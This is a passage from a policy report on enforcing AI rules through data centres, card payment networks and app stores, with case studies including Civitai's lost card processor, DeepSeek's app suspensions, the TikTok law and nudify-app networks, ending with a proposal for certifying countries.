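Most of this is ordinary caution, not yet de-risking. The banks are questioning borrowers one at a time, and repayment does depend on the licence. OCBC, one of the Singapore banks, reviewed its clients and found no major problem, because most of its data-centre lending serves large American cloud companies. The fund that left the Thai project comes closer to avoiding a whole class of customers, though its reasons are not public. These reports cover less than three weeks, and many rely on unnamed bankers.

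Landlords have a stronger motive to over-comply. In the invented Malaysian data centre, the Singapore company with the doubtful parent would rent 200 of the 4,000 chips, or 5% of the business. If keeping it adds more than five percentage points to the chance of losing a year's revenue, the operator is better off turning it away, even if the parent later turns out to be in Denmark. The operator would also save the cost of checking. Real landlords have so far acted against firms that the US government has named. DayOne, a large data-centre owner, is ending its contracts with a blacklisted Megaspeed subsidiary that had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

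Over time the checks may extend to customers who have no connection to China. 方 reports that Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects data centres to make customers disclose who really uses the computing power and report changes of ownership. A large American cloud company can handle that work and needs no licence in the five countries if its suppliers file their reports. A small local company has to apply for a licence and satisfy its bank, so it may lose business to the American companies even if it has never had a Chinese customer. Nvidia has begun to guarantee some customers' chip loans and to promise to rent computing power from them. This resembles the Pacific's publicly funded correspondent bank, except that Nvidia profits when the loans go through.

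### Headquarters instead of conduct

The November rule shows that a government can make data centres around the world check who their customers are, but it does not require them to check whether those customers' models are safe. A data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company that will use them to read hospital scans. A German company does not trigger the remote-access rule by using 8,000 chips in the same building to train a hacking tool without any testing. If that company were American, its own chip imports would also be exempt from the five-country licence.

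The Bureau can reasonably defend testing where a customer's parent company is headquartered. The rule is meant to keep military and intelligence capability from certain governments, so the parent's location is relevant. A data centre can also check that location, whereas it cannot check a customer's intentions. The test also prevents some jurisdiction shopping, because renting servers in a lenient country no longer helps a Chinese firm. A firm could still avoid the test by moving its parent company out of China. The required ownership checks should reveal such moves, though these cases may be hard to judge when the founders have moved and the investors have not.

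A rule against unsafe conduct can't use that shortcut, because a developer from any country might skip its tests, and a firm that did nothing wrong should be able to prove it. The 2024 proposal came closer to such a rule, since Commerce could have restricted a customer for how it used American clouds. But those restrictions would have been triggered by cyberattacks, which leave victims and traces, and a provider has no such evidence when a developer skips a safety test.

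An outside auditor could examine the model, while the data centre checked only that the customer held a valid certificate before renting it more than a set amount of computing power. The operator would need the same records of identity, ownership and volume that it must now collect for the US government, but for every large customer, including American ones. A refused customer would know what to fix. The cost would fall hardest on small developers, so the threshold would have to be much higher than 760 chips. The certificate check would not apply to a developer that buys its own chips, which is one reason to keep some control over chip sales.

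## Using payment networks against AI services

A cloud provider can't cut off a developer that runs its model on its own chips, but a developer that sells to the public still has to collect payment, usually by card. Card networks already decide which merchants may use them, and researchers have measured the effects on sellers of losing their accounts.

### Where a card payment can fail

Suppose a parent in Canada pays $20 on the tutoring company's website for a month of its chatbot.

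1. The website passes the card details to a payment processor, such as Stripe, which forwards them to the merchant's bank, the bank that collects card payments for the company.
2. The merchant's bank sends a request through Visa's or Mastercard's network to the parent's bank, which issued the card.
3. The parent's bank checks the account, the merchant's country and a code for its type of business, then approves or refuses the payment.
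4. Within a day or so the parent's bank sends the money to the merchant's bank, which pays the company after taking fees.

If a customer disputes a charge and the merchant has vanished, the merchant's bank bears the loss, so the bank has its own reasons to vet merchants. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a seller in a risky trade could pay 10% or more of each sale in fees, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop. The bank would also commonly hold back a tenth of the seller's revenue for three to six months.

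| Who acts | What it can do | Which sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's bank | Refuse payments to the merchant | Sales to that bank's cardholders |
| The card network | Fine the merchant's bank, or bar it from serving merchants | All card sales by that bank's merchants, if it is barred |
| The merchant's bank | Close the merchant's account | The merchant's card sales in every country |
| The processor | End its contract | The merchant's card sales in every country, until it finds another processor |

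A regulator can give orders to card-issuing banks in its own country even when the seller is abroad. The card networks' contracts reach further because they forbid merchants to sell anything that is illegal in the buyer's country (Krebs on Security, 2012). If somebody complains, the network warns the merchant's bank, which can contest the complaint or stop the sales, and faces rising fines if it does neither. A Canadian ban on a type of chatbot could therefore bind a merchant's bank in Latvia without a treaty, much as American rules reach the bank in Port Moresby through its dollar account.

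### Spammers and their banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the business of selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software through spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, placed more than 100 orders, and worked with a card-issuing bank to see where the money went. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

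A spammer could replace a web address for under a dollar and rent a new server just as easily, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether closing accounts worked. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales programmes, and 429 went through. Meanwhile, brand owners placed their own test orders, traced the merchant accounts and complained to the card networks. The accounts usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers compared them with accounts that fell out of use without a known complaint.

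| What the seller did next | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Took payments through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Took payments through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Completed no further sale to the researchers | 21% | 18% |

Overall, complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in held-back revenue, but barely raised the share who stopped selling altogether. Sales ended after six of the 16 complaints about pirated software, however, compared with four of the 32 about medicines. One software maker had pursued every programme that sold pirated software and then each new account the programmes opened, whereas the complaints about medicines were less consistent. These numbers are small, but they fit what sellers were telling each other. By late 2011 a user of a Russian-language forum was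 reporting that all the pirated-software programmes had closed.

The surviving sellers adapted. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. After Visa tightened its rules in 2011, sellers began to pose as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study almost 70% of the codes were wrong. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to screen out investigators, although one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders then went through. McCoy (2016) described rogue processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. According to all the accounts McCoy and colleagues had, moves to PayPal and Bitcoin failed during the study years.

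Test purchases should be easier with AI, because an investigator can buy a month of a chatbot and see what it does within minutes. But brand owners paid for the complaints about spam because they were losing sales, and two programmes selling software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products. Nobody has the same commercial interest in reporting a chatbot that skips an age check, so a regulator would have to make the purchases and complaints.

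### Offshore gambling

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that card-issuing banks refuse payments to any bank known to serve spammers. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* reported that the researchers thought banks could update such a "financial blacklist" faster than sellers could open new accounts. According to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*, they also pointed out that similar restrictions already applied to some online gambling.

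The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which the US Congress passed in October 2006, forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets and requires banks and payment networks to adopt procedures to block them. It also protects a bank from liability for refusing a payment that it reasonably believes to be unlawful. A respondent bank would want the opposite, a safe harbour for banks that accept payments. The Act relies on other laws to define which bets are unlawful, so a cautious bank could refuse every payment with a gambling code and face no claim from a lawful casino.

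PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company and listed in London, lost more than half its market value in a day and stopped serving Americans when the law was signed. Privately owned rivals such as PokerStars stayed and took over its customers, so for four and a half years the law mainly removed the company that had to answer to public shareholders. In April 2011, federal prosecutors charged the founders of the three largest remaining poker sites, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases of jewellery and golf balls.

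Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed many gambling sites, had already challenged older American gambling laws at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict remote gambling to protect public morals. It ruled against Washington on a narrower point, that an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets that foreign companies could not. In December 2007 arbitrators put Antigua's loss at $21 million a year, far below the $3.4 billion it had claimed, and allowed it to retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property. WTO members gave final authorisation in January 2013, but Antigua did not use it for years afterwards.

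Antigua won its WTO case against US restrictions on online gambling but gained little. China or the EU could retaliate effectively, so a government that blocks payments to foreign chatbots should apply the same rule to its own developers, as fairness would also require.

American states are now testing how far they can go against intermediaries. Lucy (2026) reported in August that a casino case named five payment companies as defendants, in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit*. In September, Connecticut widened its campaign against sports prediction markets by sending cease-and-desist orders to nine companies, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Targets Prediction Markets' Distribution Stack* (2026).

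### Civitai loses its card processor

The best-documented AI case is Civitai, an American site where people share image-making models and generate pictures using paid credits called Buzz. Much of the material is sexual. 404 Media, a technology news site, has repeatedly shown that people used Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent (*Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

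Civitai says payment processors gave it an ultimatum in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose its card payments. In May it instead tightened its rules on adult material and on depictions of real people. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (Civitai, 2025) records that the processor left anyway on 22 May, a day earlier than agreed. Days later the site banned all content depicting real people, which years of criticism had not led it to do. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai said the ban was required to continue talks with specialist payment firms.

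Civitai sold annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz before the cut-off, then turned to gift cards and cryptocurrency. Civitai (2025) disclosed that the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some of the missing buyers had probably stocked up in May, so the lasting loss may be smaller.

In October the company split its service into Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content that accepted cards through Stripe, and the main site, which kept sexual content and other ways to pay. The company also promised software that would let anyone run a copy of the site, so that no payment firm or government could shut it down. Sogni (2026), a competitor with an interest in the comparison, states that the sexual content moved to a separate address, civitai.red, in April 2026 and that users there can pay only in cryptocurrency. According to Releasebot's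 *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), both sites were still running in November 2026, and the company was checking model listings on civitai.com for mature content.

The pressure worked on a company that wanted to keep its card customers, but it was imprecise. Processors objected to lawful sexual images as well as to images of real people, and Civitai lost card payments for everything it sold, including harmless pictures, for almost five months. Enforcement was also uneven. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted sexual and celebrity models in July 2025 because of payment pressure. Sogni, however, advertises more than 50 uncensored models and accepts cards.

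### Letters and seizures over deepfakes

On 22 August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes made without consent (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the companies to explain how they withdrew payment services from sellers of these images and of the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They were "glad to see" that some payment firms had acted, citing the Civitai cut-off in a footnote. Mastercard told Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases brought to its attention.

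Authorities have also acted without payment firms. The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images, real or faked, within 48 hours of a valid request. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites with deepfakes of about 1,200 celebrities (Bradbury, 2026, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*). A seizure takes a site offline even if it charges nothing or accepts only cryptocurrency, but unlike action by payment firms, it requires a court's approval and jurisdiction over the web address or the server.

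Payment processors also act against material unrelated to deepfakes. In the same month, pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists, suspended posts of sexual and violent fiction, some of them years old, and publicly attributed the suspensions to concerns raised by payment processors (Amber V, 2026, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*).

### When officials ask instead of ordering

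Informal pressure on payment firms is quick and needs no new statute, and a firm may welcome a reason to drop a customer it never wanted. But the target gets no hearing and often cannot find out who made the decision.

Operation Choke Point shows both the value and the risk of enforcing rules through payment providers. From 2013 the US Justice Department investigated banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. It had good cause in some cases, such as that of Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, which agreed in January 2014 to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had also published a list of "high-risk" trades that included lawful ones, such as ammunition sales and payday lending, alongside scams. Lawful businesses complained that banks were dropping them to please the government.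 The regulator withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department said in August 2017 that the operation was over.

American courts have limited officials' use of payment networks against businesses that involve speech. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with a large section for sexual services. Within days both stopped processing payments for the site, including those for plainly legal advertisements. In November a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, holding that an official may criticise a company but may not threaten its suppliers to silence it. The court found the threat unlawful even though Dart had no power to regulate card networks.

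The Supreme Court took a similar view in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its politics. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. They found useful the four factors that lower courts had used to tell persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. In 2025 the appeals court still shielded Vullo from paying damages, so a victim of such pressure may win on the constitutional question and recover no money.

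The attorneys general wrote carefully by these measures. They opened with their respect for the First Amendment and made requests. South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, a signatory, was less careful four days later. He announced that he had put the companies "on notice" to stop or "face potential legal consequences", according to his office's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). He has a good defence so long as he means illegal images, since officials may threaten to enforce the law. The defence weakens if payment firms also drop lawful material, as Civitai's did.

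The courts' test does not apply when no official is involved. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment firms to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. In July 2025, the game store Steam then removed many sexual games, and itch.io, a smaller store, hid its adult games from search. Mastercard denied requiring any of this. Steam's owner, Valve, answered that its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage Mastercard's brand, so game developers could not tell which company to appeal to.

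President Trump pushed in the opposite direction on 7 August 2025, when he signed an executive order on fair banking. He told bank regulators to drop "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for institutions that had refused customers over politics, religion or lawful business. The attorneys general wrote their letter 15 days later. A payment firm can satisfy both the order and the letter only if it can tell unlawful AI services from lawful but embarrassing ones. A regulator could make that much easier by naming the unlawful services and citing the law they have broken.

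### Which AI rules suit payments

| Service | How the developer gets paid | Effect of losing card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription chatbot on a website | Cards | Strong |
| Subscription inside a phone app | Apple or Google collects the money | Weak, unless the store also acts |
| Free chatbot | Advertisers or investors pay by bank transfer | Weak |
| Model sold to large companies | Invoices and bank transfers | Weak |
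| State-funded model | Government budget | None |
| Open-weight model, free to download | Often nobody pays | None |

Payment networks are well suited to enforcing rules on paid consumer services when a test buyer can check compliance, such as whether a chatbot verifies ages or whether an image generator will undress a real person in a photograph. They are a poor way to enforce rules on free tools, which is a serious gap. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes how researchers found such models on Hugging Face, a large site where anyone can download models.

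Card networks are most useful against a paid service when app stores act too. The tutoring company in the earlier example made 60% of its $20 million profit through the stores. A 50% chance of removal cost it an expected $3 million, because half of those subscribers would move to its website. If the card networks also refused the website, and 47% of customers there found another way to pay, the same share of buyers that Civitai kept, former app subscribers would provide 14% of the original profit and existing website customers 19%. The company would lose the other 67%, or $13.4 million, so a 50% chance of losing both channels would cost it an expected $6.7 million. Parents are probably less willing than Civitai's users to pay in cryptocurrency, so the real loss could be higher.

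A payment network can also demand proof of good conduct in advance. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to ensure that the sites document the age and consent of the people shown. A bank could similarly demand a safety certificate from an AI merchant. These demands also affect honest sellers. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. An industry representative told 404 Media, in *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, that excluding sex workers pushes them towards services that take a much larger cut of their income.

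A regulator that wants to limit the effect to its own country should start with the card-issuing banks there. It could give a developer notice and a chance to reply, then publish a list of merchants whose payments those banks must refuse. The developer would lose only its customers in that country, whereas a processor that drops it cuts off its card sales everywhere. Norway has used its own banks against foreign gambling companies since 2010, so a country does not need to host Visa or Mastercard to try this. It does need staff to keep making test purchases, because a listed merchant can return under another name and business code.

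## Using app stores against AI services

App stores examine each product before it goes on sale, while card networks learn what a merchant sells from test purchases or complaints. Of the AI layers, app stores did best on the five criteria for a chokepoint. Several governments have already used app stores against foreign developers, with very different results.

### What a store controls

If the tutoring company sells its chatbot through a store, that store has four holds on it.

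| Control | What the store can do | Where its control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Test the app before release and reject updates | Content that the app loads from a website can change without an update |
| Listing | Remove the app in one country or everywhere, and block search terms that lead to it | The company's website and other ways to install software |
| In-app payment | Collect subscriptions, keep a commission (usually 15 to 30%) and withhold payouts | Payments that the company takes on its website |
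| Developer account | Close the account, which removes all the company's apps | A new account in another name |

Apple and Google have some power over software that never passes through their own stores. Most iPhone users can't install such software, but Apple has had to allow rival stores in the EU since March 2024, and it still screens the apps they sell. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) reports that in October Apple extended its bans on apps that assist human trafficking or child exploitation to apps distributed outside its own store. Android users can install software from outside Google's store, but Google announced in August 2025 that developers of those apps would also have to prove their identity, starting in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

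Removing an app from a store normally does not delete copies already installed on phones. In the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones. This limit is partly a choice, since Google has remotely deleted malware from phones.

### DeepSeek in three countries

In January 2025 a free chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek topped the download charts. South Korea's privacy regulator concluded that DeepSeek had neglected Korean data-protection law and advised it to suspend the app while making changes. DeepSeek agreed, and downloads stopped in both Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

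In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text of users' prompts, which it sent to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

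European regulators achieved less through app stores. In Italy, DeepSeek's app disappeared from the stores a day before the privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store must examine such a report and decide whether to act on it. If it keeps content it knows to be illegal, it can lose its protection from liability. Kamp's report was not an order to remove the app, and neither company announced a removal.

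Much of the difference probably comes from how hard it was to comply. DeepSeek could make the Korean changes in weeks. Kamp objected to the Chinese authorities' wide access to data held in China, which DeepSeek couldn't change without moving its servers. A later Italian case fits this explanation. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed an investigation after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong, which was an easy change to make.

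### China's licence check

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. About two weeks earlier, Apple had reportedly removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store, many of which gave users access to ChatGPT. It told developers that they needed a licence.

Apple only had to check whether a developer had a licence, not judge how its chatbot behaved. A data centre could similarly check for a safety certificate before renting out chips. Chinese developers had a way to get back into the store, and regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Foreign developers had little prospect of approval, and China's internet filters blocked many of the websites users might have used instead. Few other governments could, or would want to, block both the apps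 and the websites.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The law put the penalties on the app stores that distributed or updated TikTok and the firms that hosted it. Each risked up to $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million users.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. TikTok went offline on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The service returned about 14 hours later because President-elect Donald Trump had promised not to penalise the companies behind it. Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, had assured them in writing that they would face no penalty.

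Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture and kept 19.9% of it, just below the law's 20% limit. The law also required an end to ByteDance's influence over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, and critics doubted that the deal achieved this.

For those 14 hours, the law stopped the service even for people who already had the app, because it applied to hosts as well as stores. After that, its force depended on whether companies believed the government would collect the penalties. For a full year an administration suspended a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld. An AI developer could reasonably hope for similar treatment if its home government had something to offer in trade talks.

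### Counting apps that make fake nudes

"Nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, are a good test of whether app stores can enforce an AI rule. Both stores already ban them, hardly any government defends them, and a tester can see the violation immediately. If stores struggle to enforce this ban, they will probably do worse with rules on training or children's data, where violations are hidden.

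The most quoted figures come from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. *Broken Promises*, its January 2026 investigation, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. In October the group counted 135 apps, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

For the October count, the group created four accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old American boy and searched for 14 terms, from the explicit "undress" to the ordinary "AI photo editor". Both stores blocked four of the terms, and Apple blocked one more. Researchers tested the first 15 results for each remaining term, using AI-made pictures of women who do not exist.

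The resulting list is broad. According to Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026), it includes conventional photo editors, and the totals cover all uses of them. It also includes apps that can put a person in a bikini or lingerie, which Apple does not consider nudification. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the group did not say how many of the 135 apps can produce a fully nude image.

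The average app on the list has about 41 million downloads, which suggests that popular general-purpose editors dominate the totals. The apps earned $3.9 billion worldwide, of which the stores receive only a commission. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) incorrectly treats the full amount as the stores' own revenue.

Even leaving aside the large totals, the stores are failing. Both base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps. Through his Apple account, the boy could get 24 of the apps with parental controls on and 61 with them off. Through his Google account, he could get 51 with controls on and 47 with them off. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reported that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make fake nudes. The stores could afford to run the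 same test on every such app.

### San Francisco's letters

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, first went after the operators, suing 16 undressing websites in August 2024 that had received more than 200 million visits in six months (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit*, 2024). By February 2026 he had sued 22 operators (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

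TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google* (2026) reports that Chiu turned to the app stores on 16 July 2026. In letters to Apple and Google, Chiu named 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, and accused the companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal images by hosting the apps, processing payments and taking a share. Chiu demanded that they remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers and regularly check for replacements. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply or face possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

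Google said it had removed all five. Apple removed three, began closing those developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. This was a good result for two letters. They were also more precise than the pressure on Civitai, because Chiu named specific apps and the law they allegedly broke. But a city attorney's investigators can name only the apps they find.

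### The network of more than 400

In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many posed as everyday services, such as language lessons or workout coaching, and hid their sexual deepfake tools from app-store reviewers. WIRED traced the network to Chinese developers and a company registered in Hong Kong, KeLing Technology Limited, which did not respond to its questions.

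The figure of 400 includes both apps and websites. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), which summarises the investigation, reports that 27 of the apps were in Google's store in September and that Apple later removed 19. The 27 had more than 350,000 downloads in total, an average of about 13,000 each.

Removing the apps hardly slowed the operator, which at one point was registering about 30 app websites a week. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and Apple acted after WIRED shared the domains, but similar apps were still appearing as the magazine finished its reporting. Meta had banned the operator from advertising in 2025 after it ignored a cease-and-desist letter, but researchers linked tens of thousands of explicit ads to the network in 2026.

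A rough calculation shows why the operator kept going. One of the apps sold a pack of credits for about $4. If one user in 20 buys one pack and the store keeps 15%, each download earns the operator about 17 cents. If a new account and a slightly altered app cost $300, the operator breaks even after about 1,800 downloads. Advertising would raise that number, but an app that reaches 13,000 downloads before removal probably still makes money.

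The stores could make these apps less profitable by keeping the money. Apple pays developers some weeks after a sale and can withhold payments when it closes an account for fraud, so quick removal could leave the operator with costs and no revenue. The director of the Tech Transparency Project told WIRED that technology companies should explain where the money from these apps goes.

Closing an account also works only if the store recognises the expelled developer when it returns under another name. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect traders' identity and contact details and to try to verify them. Since February 2025 Apple has removed apps from its EU stores if the developer has not declared whether it is a trader. A Hong Kong shell company might pass this check. A correspondent bank would also ask who owns the company, and an app store could do the same.

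### Apple's new guidelines

Apple changed its App Store rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on a forthcoming report. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), guideline 1.2 now explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-made ones. A new guideline, 2.5.19, lets Apple remove apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and expel their developers from its developer programme.

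Apple had already banned both kinds of conduct. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) argues that review cannot stop developers from changing an app after approval, so Apple can only punish them afterwards. Apple said it had suspended tens of thousands of apps for such tactics in the past year, which supports this argument. The change to guideline 1.2 may matter more for makers of ordinary photo editors, who want to stay in the store and can add filters.

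xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is an example. Users had complained that people were using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. Earlier in 2026 Apple warned xAI that it would remove the app if this continued, as IT之家 reports. xAI added safeguards, and Apple then approved the updated version. A large American company therefore changed its product because of a private warning, though this did not settle the matter. Sherman reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November over Grok's handling of sexualised images.

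Stricter enforcement can also harm honest developers. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, describing a termination letter sent to the developer of an AI photo app. The letter named no app, date or screenshot. When Shoemaker ran review, only Apple's fraud team ended accounts on these grounds, but since mid-2026 the reviewers have apparently done so themselves, without outside checks. Banks behaved in much the same way when they dropped money-transfer companies, and giving notice and a specific reason would help in both cases.

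### The EU ban

The EU has banned the tools themselves. An amendment to its AI Act prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The European Parliament's March version exempted systems with effective safeguards, so that the ban would not cover every image generator that someone might misuse.

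Like the rest of the Act, the ban also covers developers outside the EU who serve its market. Fines for prohibited systems can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The EU would struggle to collect such a fine from a shell company in Hong Kong, so a case against one would probably proceed as follows.

1. A national authority tests the app and establishes that it makes the banned images.
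2. It orders the developer to withdraw the app from the EU.
3. If the developer does not respond, the authority notifies Apple and Google. They then know that they are distributing an illegal product, and they risk liability if they keep it.
4. If the developer moves to a website, the authority can, as a last resort, require internet providers to restrict access to it under the EU's market-surveillance rules.

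This is a stronger position than Kamp had with DeepSeek, because the authority can prove the violation by using the app, without knowing what happens on a server in China. The stores also have more to lose, because the Commission can fine very large platforms, including both app stores, up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they fail to manage the risks their services create.

But someone still has to find each new copy, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act have many other duties. It is too early to know whether the ban has reduced the number of such apps available in the EU.

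### Removing lawful apps

Governments have used the same power against speech and private communication. In September 2021, on the first day of a parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by supporters of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram from its Chinese store on the orders of China's internet regulator. Apple removed 1,474 apps at governments' request in 2022, 1,435 of them at China's.

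Democracies have done this too. In October 2025, after a gunman attacked an immigration office in Dallas, Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, arguing that it put officers at risk. Apple removed it the same day. The developer, Joshua Aaron, sued officials that December, arguing that they had coerced Apple into suppressing lawful speech. Like the sheriff who wrote to the card networks about Backpage, Bondi put pressure on a supplier instead of taking the publisher to court.

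An order to remove a voting app looks much the same to an app store as an order to remove a nudify app. Once stores have staff and procedures for removing AI apps at a regulator's request, other governments can ask them to use the same staff and procedures. Stores find it hard to refuse in countries where their owners have employees, factories or large sales.

An enforcement scheme could reduce the risk that governments abuse app removals. Officials should have to make requests in writing and cite the law that the app breaks, and stores should publish the requests. A removal should apply only in the country that asked for it. The developer should get a reason and a chance to appeal, as the Digital Services Act already requires for many removals in the EU. These rules would not restrain a government that ignores its own courts, but they would make abuse easier to see.

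Rival stores and direct installation prevent any one company from removing an app from every phone, which protects lawful apps but also helps nudify developers. A country that enforces its AI rules through app stores has to accept either some evasion or some risk of censorship, and for most AI rules a little evasion is less harmful.

### What made developers comply

DeepSeek and xAI both changed their products. Both were well known and wanted to keep users who find apps through the official stores. Each also knew what would satisfy the regulator or the store and could do it without giving up its business. Apple's threat applied only to the iPhone version of Grok, and the Korean suspension did not affect DeepSeek's website or existing users, so even limited pressure can be enough when the fix is easy.

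Large, known developers can still refuse an expensive demand, as DeepSeek did in Germany, or wait for politicians to intervene on their behalf, as TikTok did. In both cases the stores needed a credible reason to act. The report against DeepSeek, which they could review and set aside, had little effect, but a possible $850 billion penalty made them remove TikTok, one of the most popular apps in the United States, overnight.

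The nudify network had no reputation to lose and could replace an app in days. Removing apps one by one only moves such an operator to a new account. Stores would do more by checking who owns each developer account, withholding the proceeds and testing popular image apps after approval. Card networks would have to deal with the websites that charge by card.

App stores have also done little to change government policy. South Korea got DeepSeek to change its conduct in ten weeks, but China did not rewrite its data laws, and Hong Kong has not closed its company register to firms like KeLing.

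## Listing countries for AI: who sets the standard, who assesses, how a country gets off

Removing an app or closing a card account can change what one company does, but regulators would need something closer to a FATF listing to change a government's policy. No such system exists for AI, though several people have proposed one.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed design is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify a country's oversight of its AI industry instead of certifying each firm, an approach called jurisdictional certification. It would not cover military AI.

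1. The IAIO sets minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks that the country has adopted the rules and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
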